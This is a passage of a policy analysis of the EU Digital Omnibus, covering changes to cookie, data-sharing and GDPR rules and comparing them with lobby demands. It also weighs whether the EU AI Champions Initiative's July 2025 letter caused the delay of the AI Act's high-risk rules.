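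The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before storing or reading information on a visitor's device, unless doing so is technically necessary or the visitor has asked for the service. The GDPR then governs what the website does with any personal data it collects. The Commission proposes to bring both steps under the GDPR when personal data is involved. The new Article 88a would require no consent for transmitting a communication, providing a requested service, measuring a site's own audience in aggregate or keeping the service secure. Visitors could refuse everything else with one click, and the site could not ask again for six months.

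An online shop that only counts its visitors would no longer need a cookie banner. According to the Commission's description of its proposal, the shop would still need their consent to let an advertising company track them across the web. The law firm Arendt reads the proposal more broadly in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, counting up to ten grounds for access to a device, including legitimate interest, instead of consent alone. If Arendt is right, advertisers could try to justify some tracking without consent.

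Article 88b would let people set their preference once, for example in their browser, and require websites to respect it. Websites would have to comply starting six months after the necessary technical standards became available. News publishers and other media services would be exempt because they depend on advertising. Article 88b was the only part of the package that civil society welcomed, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

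### Data sharing and cyber incidents

The Commission would merge three laws into the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected devices and switching between cloud services. The three are the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data. The merger would also change some of the rules:

- Authorities could demand companies' data only in connection with public emergencies, instead of for any "exceptional need".
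- A maker of connected tractors could refuse to share trade secrets if there was a high risk that they would leak to a country with weaker protection.
- Public bodies could charge very large companies more for reusing public data.
- Intermediaries that help others share data could choose whether to join the EU's scheme for them, which is now compulsory.

The Commission proposes a single entry point for reporting cyber incidents, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its example is a ransomware attack on a railway company that stops services and steals personal data. The company now has to report the attack to different authorities under different laws. Under the proposal, it would file one report, which the system would pass on to them. In a survey the Commission cites, 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority, and 21% had to notify five.

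The entry point would leave the reporting duties unchanged, but a separate amendment to the GDPR would relax one of them. Companies would have to tell data protection authorities only about breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They would still have to keep records of other breaches.

### What lobby groups had asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl set the Commission's wording beside the demands of companies and their associations. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, like CCIA, represent large technology companies, and ITI is an American technology association. The matches vary in closeness:

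| Subject | Lobby demand | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data (Article 4) | DigitalEurope: coded data is not personal for recipients who cannot identify anyone | Largely the same |
| Access requests (Article 12) | Google: allow refusal if a reply takes disproportionate effort | Allow refusal if the person abuses the right |
| AI development (Article 88c) | CCIA and DigitalEurope: confirm legitimate interest as a basis | The same, with safeguards |
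| Sensitive data in training (Article 9) | Dot Europe: AI models need access to such data | Tolerate only leftovers |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Insurance Europe: replace the prohibition with an individual right | Keep the restriction but loosen it |
| Cookies (Article 88a) | Google and Microsoft: move the rule to the GDPR or exempt more uses | Both, with consent still the main rule |
| Bias detection (Article 4a) | Google and ITI: extend the permission to all AI systems and GPAI models | The same, with safeguards |

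The closest matches concern personal data, AI development and bias detection. Google and the Commission wanted to change the same paragraph on access requests for different reasons, and the German government had also lobbied for a change there. The two watchdogs themselves attribute the loosening of Article 22 mainly to insurers.

The comparison does not mention the EU AI Champions Initiative. The initiative's July letter referred to "broader digital regulations" but did not mention any specific change to the GDPR. General Catalyst's February 2025 call for easier data sharing fits the merger of the data laws but is too general to match to any particular provision.

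### Progress in the Council and Parliament

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. According to government sources cited by Rudl, Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

The Council rejected the new definition of personal data, which privacy groups had attacked and member states had opposed since February. It wants rules and guidance on coding data instead. It also rejected the browser setting for cookies, the one cookie reform privacy groups had welcomed, after Germany and France warned of harm to European business. Cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive with more exemptions from consent, and sites would have to wait four months before asking for consent again. For cyber incidents, the Council prefers national reporting portals to a single EU one.

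The Council moved towards the Commission on AI training. In April 2026 it opposed Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. But the Council's October position allows companies to train AI on personal data under the GDPR's existing rule on legitimate interest, with a right to object. It also allows some use of sensitive data in training, with new safeguards. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier draft would have excluded data from users' prompts from the exception for sensitive data.

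Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions alone. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating with the Council.

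## Did the letter cause the delay? The evidence for and against

The initiative asked for a delay in July 2025, and a year later EU law contained one. The letter caused that delay only if, without it, the Commission would have proposed no delay, or a shorter, later or narrower one. Influence here means this kind of causal effect. It is often confused with preference attainment and access, which are easier to observe. Preference attainment is the degree to which an outcome matches what a group asked for, whatever caused the match. Access is contact with the people who decide, who can meet a company and still ignore its request.

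Researchers who study EU lobbying mostly trace a decision step by step, ask participants who they think had influence, or compare the positions of many groups with the outcome. The last method, which measures preference attainment, works best across many laws, where luck should roughly even out. Tracing is more useful for a single law because it can show whether officials changed course after receiving a demand.

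The claim that the letter caused the delay rests on four premises:

1. The Commission was not already heading for such a delay when the letter arrived.
2. The delay resembles the initiative's request more than it resembles other requests.
3. The initiative could reach the people who decided, directly or through others.
4. The other causes would not have produced the same delay without the letter.

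### What the Commission was considering before the letter

The first premise is false as stated. DLA Piper (2025) mentions reports from May 2025 that the Commission might postpone parts of the AI Act. On 2 June the Polish government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, raised the idea with ministers in a note, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the European Union, 2025). Poland suggested reusing the "stop-the-clock" from the EU's sustainability omnibus for technology laws whose compliance tools, such as standards, were not available, and gave the AI Act as one of two examples. A day later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* that the Commission was already considering this approach.

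Ministers discussed postponement on 6 June. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, reports that Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply. Germany was open to an extension, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Spain's minister, Oscar López Águeda, wanted to align the timelines rather than pause any of them. According to Andrews, Virkkunen told the meeting that postponing parts of the Act should remain possible in case the standards and guidelines were late.

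The companies published their letter four weeks after that meeting. In it they "welcome recent discussions" about postponement, so they did not claim to have started them. A government had already made even their most distinctive demand, a two-year delay for every obligation that had not yet taken effect.

Besides promising a decision in August, Virkkunen told Politico in the week of the letter that companies should have one year to comply after the standards were finished, as a journalist recalled at the European Commission briefing on 4 July. Bertuzzi reported on 11 June in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (2025) that talks inside the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk rules. The main features of the November proposal were therefore in circulation by early July: a delay for high-risk systems only, tied to the standards and followed by a transition period.

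The letter may still have contributed to the delay. The Commission was considering a delay but had not decided on one, and Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews in June that the Commission was "heavily divided". A letter from the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and ASML could have helped those who wanted a delay. Showing that it did would require evidence from the Commission's internal debate, such as a memo that cites the letter or an official who remembers it changing minds.

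Other business groups quite probably helped to put the stop-the-clock before ministers, about a month before the initiative published its letter. The Polish note explains that it favours ideas that several groups had raised. It presents the stop-the-clock as an idea from stakeholders but does not identify who suggested it. In April the Polish government had invited 13 associations, including DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and ITI, to a roundtable with Commission representatives. The initiative was not among them.

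### From August to the proposal in November

Virkkunen's August deadline passed without a decision. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, observed that the wait gave opponents of the rules time to lobby. In early September the Commission put the decision off again. Bertuzzi's *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (2025) reported administrative reasons: an AI strategy for industry and the national authorities that would supervise the Act were both late.

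Meanwhile, the demand for a pause was spreading among people the Commission could not easily ignore. On 29 August the French and German governments promised the Commission a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report shaped the EU's competitiveness agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood, but he was content with the rules that already applied. Kroet and Genovese (2025), in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, quote him as saying that the codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, had "clarified responsibilities". Draghi thus supported half of the letter's request but weakened the case for the rest.

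Denmark, which had chaired the Council since July, asked the other governments on 23 September whether late standards could justify a pause. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* describes their disagreement. The Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, firmly supported a pause. She asked what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply, and said, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters too, and describes the Commission in October as little inclined to reopen the matter. The Commission may instead have been undecided, since it had twice postponed its decision without ruling out a pause.

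Stieffatre also recounts a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil liberties group that had brought regulators, governments and NGOs together in September. The group called the stop-the-clock debate a "vicious circle" because the prospect of a pause could lead governments to delay naming their supervisory authorities. The Commission later cited the lack of designated authorities as a reason for the pause.

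The general postponement of the high-risk rules appeared late in the Commission's drafts. On 8 November *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, described a one-year grace period that the Commission was discussing informally with national capitals. CMS's summary of the leaked text, *LEAKED* (2025), lists a one-year grace period for watermarking AI-generated content but no general postponement of the high-risk rules. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that by 18 November the draft had moved the start of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, citing the difficulty of establishing standards.

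If the CMS summary is complete, the Commission either added the most important delay to its text in the last weeks or kept it out of the circulating draft until then. Either way, the decisive step came about four months after the letter. By then Draghi and several governments had also intervened, and there had been a public consultation. That makes it hard to attribute the delay to any one of these influences, especially the letter, which came first.

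France and Germany declared their support for delaying the high-risk rules at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal. Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*, reports that they backed a one-year delay. Their public statements came too late to shape the text, though they may well have said the same in private while the Commission was consulting national governments. For Annex III systems, the Commission proposed a delay up to four months longer than the one they had publicly requested.

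### How closely the delay matches the request

The initiative asked for a 24-month delay for Annex III systems, and the Commission proposed at most 16 months. For Annex I systems, the Commission proposed at most 12 months, while the initiative had asked for 24 on the wider reading of its letter. The Commission proposed no delay for GPAI models. As in the original Act, their providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

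One could score this as 67% for Annex III, 50% for Annex I and 0% for GPAI models, or 39% on average. The average weights the three parts equally, but they do not matter equally to any particular signatory. The 50% would matter most to Philips, which makes medical devices, and the 0% to Mistral, which develops models. Czechia would get much the same score as the initiative because it had asked for much the same thing, so the score cannot be used to divide the credit between them.

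A comparison with other requests is more revealing. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote what DigitalEurope, CCIA and Meta told the Commission in the autumn consultation. Here they are beside the others:

| Who asked | Which rules | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, June 2025 | Those without compliance tools | Until the tools are ready |
| Czechia, June 2025 | All that did not yet apply | Two years |
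| The initiative, July 2025 | High-risk systems and GPAI models | Two years |
| Draghi, September 2025 | High-risk systems | Until the drawbacks are clearer |
| DigitalEurope, autumn 2025 | High-risk systems | Until at least 12 months after the standards |
| CCIA, autumn 2025 | The AI Act in general | Until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards |
| Meta, autumn 2025 | The AI Act in general | Long enough for "meaningful reforms" |
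| France and Germany, November 2025 | High-risk systems | One year |
| *Commission's proposal* | *High-risk systems* | *Until 6 or 12 months after adequate support, with a backstop* |

The proposal is closest in form to the requests of DigitalEurope and CCIA, but it gives companies less time than the associations wanted. In all three, the period before the rules apply starts when companies have what they need to comply, while the initiative named a fixed period. If the standards for a hiring program had been ready on 1 March 2027 and the Commission had confirmed this the same day, the rules would have applied from 1 September 2027 under the proposal, from March 2028 at the earliest under DigitalEurope's formula and from August 2028 under the initiative's. If the standards had taken until March 2029, DigitalEurope's formula would have postponed the rules to 2030, but under the proposal's backstop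 they would still have applied from 2 December 2027.

Parliament and the Council then replaced the mechanism with fixed dates, which brought the law closer to the form of delay the initiative had requested. That change also has a more recent source than the letter, since CCIA and DigitalEurope both wanted fixed dates after seeing the proposal. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls the link to standards "conceptually sound" but objects that it left key dates to the Commission's judgment, and asks for December 2027 and August 2028 as default dates. The association also claims to have led industry's calls for simplifying the Act since early 2025. Lobby groups have an obvious interest in claiming influence, but DigitalEurope did publish detailed recommendations in June 2025, before the letter.

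The Initiative did not get everything it asked for either. In February 2026 it urged Parliament and the Council to request a separate, fast law for the delay, so that they could take more time over deeper changes to the Act. Parliament and the Council passed the delay and the other amendments together.

The second premise therefore fails. The initiative's request was not the closest match to the proposal in scope, length or form. None of the requests in the table was for a 16-month delay. The figure may come from Virkkunen's own formula. If she expected the standards at the end of 2026, adding one year would give December 2027. This is a guess, but it would explain the figure without any lobbying.

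### Whether the companies reached the people who decided

The initiative had good access to politicians. Von der Leyen discussed its plans with participants in February 2025. A photograph in Neuhann's *KI* shows Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron with the initiative's head, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, at a meeting with investors during the Berlin summit in November. According to *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025), many of the business announcements at the summit came from the initiative's participants, and the planned projects were worth around €1 billion. Virkkunen also attended the summit, according to the German Federal Chancellor's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*.

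The Berlin meeting cannot explain the delay, because the date of December 2027 was already in the draft, but it is evidence of a relationship that may have mattered earlier. The relevant contact is between July and early November, and the Commission's account of that period is unspecific. In the proposal, which the Riigikantselei file reproduces, the Commission mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025, without naming the companies or the subjects. It also had 513 responses to its call for evidence and answers from 106 small and medium-sized firms in a separate survey. It refers readers to its staff working document for how it used this feedback.

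Finding the initiative or its signatories in meeting registers, responses or the working document would mainly show that the Commission had heard the request, which is already clear from the reply of 4 July. A draft that changed after a meeting would be more useful evidence. The "detailed proposals" that the companies mention in their letter could be just as useful. If they contained an unusual formula that later appeared in the Commission's text, such as two separate backstop dates, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

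Although the evidence of direct access is weak, the letter could still have had influence through newspapers and governments. Kroet and Genovese mentioned it when they reported Draghi's speech, and French and German ministers used arguments like those of the signatories. However, Germany had been open to a delay since June, so German ministers, at least, did not need the letter to persuade them.

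### Late standards as a sufficient reason

The fourth premise depends on how strong the other causes were. The most innocent explanation is that the Commission postponed the rules because companies could not sensibly comply with them. Virkkunen linked a delay to the standards before the letter, as did the Danish minister in October and the Commission in its proposal. The standards were indeed late. DigitalEurope cites a November 2025 report to the responsible committee which said that several would not be ready until late 2026 or 2027.

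This reading also explains which rules the Commission delayed. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which still lacked published standards, but not the GPAI duties, whose code of practice had already appeared. If lobbying strength alone had decided the outcome, the Commission would more likely have given GPAI models relief too, since the initiative, CCIA and Meta had all asked for it. Withdrawing the GPAI duties would have been awkward because they already applied by November, but the Commission could have proposed postponing their enforcement, which was still nine months away.

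The late standards do not fully explain the delay. The Act allows companies to comply without standards, so somebody had to decide that their lateness justified moving the date. The Commission could have relied on its own guidelines or common specifications, or proposed a delay of a few months instead of up to 16. Civil society groups opposed any delay despite the missing standards. The late standards made a postponement easy to justify and probably likely, but its length and form were political choices that companies and governments could influence.

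### American pressure and a European letter

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame the delay on American technology companies and the Trump administration. They write that a year-long lobbying campaign to delay the Act "has clearly paid off", and note that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. They do not name the initiative. After the May 2026 deal, Reuters (2026) also reported that some critics saw Europe caving in to Big Tech.

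There is independent evidence of American pressure. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Helzer and Torres (2025) backed the Polish idea on the day ministers discussed it. Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose laws target American technology companies. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that the EU had been "engaging" with his administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The official's account is better evidence than any available for the letter, because it describes contact between the EU and an outside party about changes to this law shortly before the proposal.

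The watchdogs' main method, comparing lobby papers with the Commission's text, cannot establish their conclusion. Two texts can match because the Commission copied a lobby group, because the lobby group repeated what the Commission had already said it would do, or because both were responding to the same problem. In July, Virkkunen had reportedly spoken of one year after the standards, and the quoted requests for 12 months date from the consultation that opened in September. DigitalEurope may have made the request earlier, but the quoted papers do not show who had the idea first. The watchdogs also leave out the governments that wanted a delay. If they had included Poland and Denmark in the comparison, Big Tech would have looked like one of several parties seeking a delay.

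American influence does not fully explain the outcome either. The Commission kept the original dates for the GPAI rules, which most directly burden large model developers, many of them American.

Finally, the letter may have given von der Leyen political cover by letting her present a delay as help for Airbus and Mistral rather than as a favour to Meta or Trump. It suited this purpose because no large American technology company had signed it and it warned that EU rules endangered "the development of European champions". The Berlin summit was useful in the same way. Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, argues that its declaration served both people who want to promote the European economy and those who want to avoid a confrontation with the United States. At the summit, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, defended the delay by saying that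 Europe must not hinder "our companies' ability to innovate" while the United States and China led the race.

The letter may have given the Commission European cover for a delay that also helped American firms. This is the most interesting account of the letter's role and the hardest to test. It doesn't require the companies to have coordinated with American firms, or even to have known they were helping them. If it were right, officials should have cited the letter when they defended the delay. The Commission instead cited delays in preparing standards and designating national authorities. Those reasons were also European and less open to the charge of serving business, so it had little need of cover from the companies.
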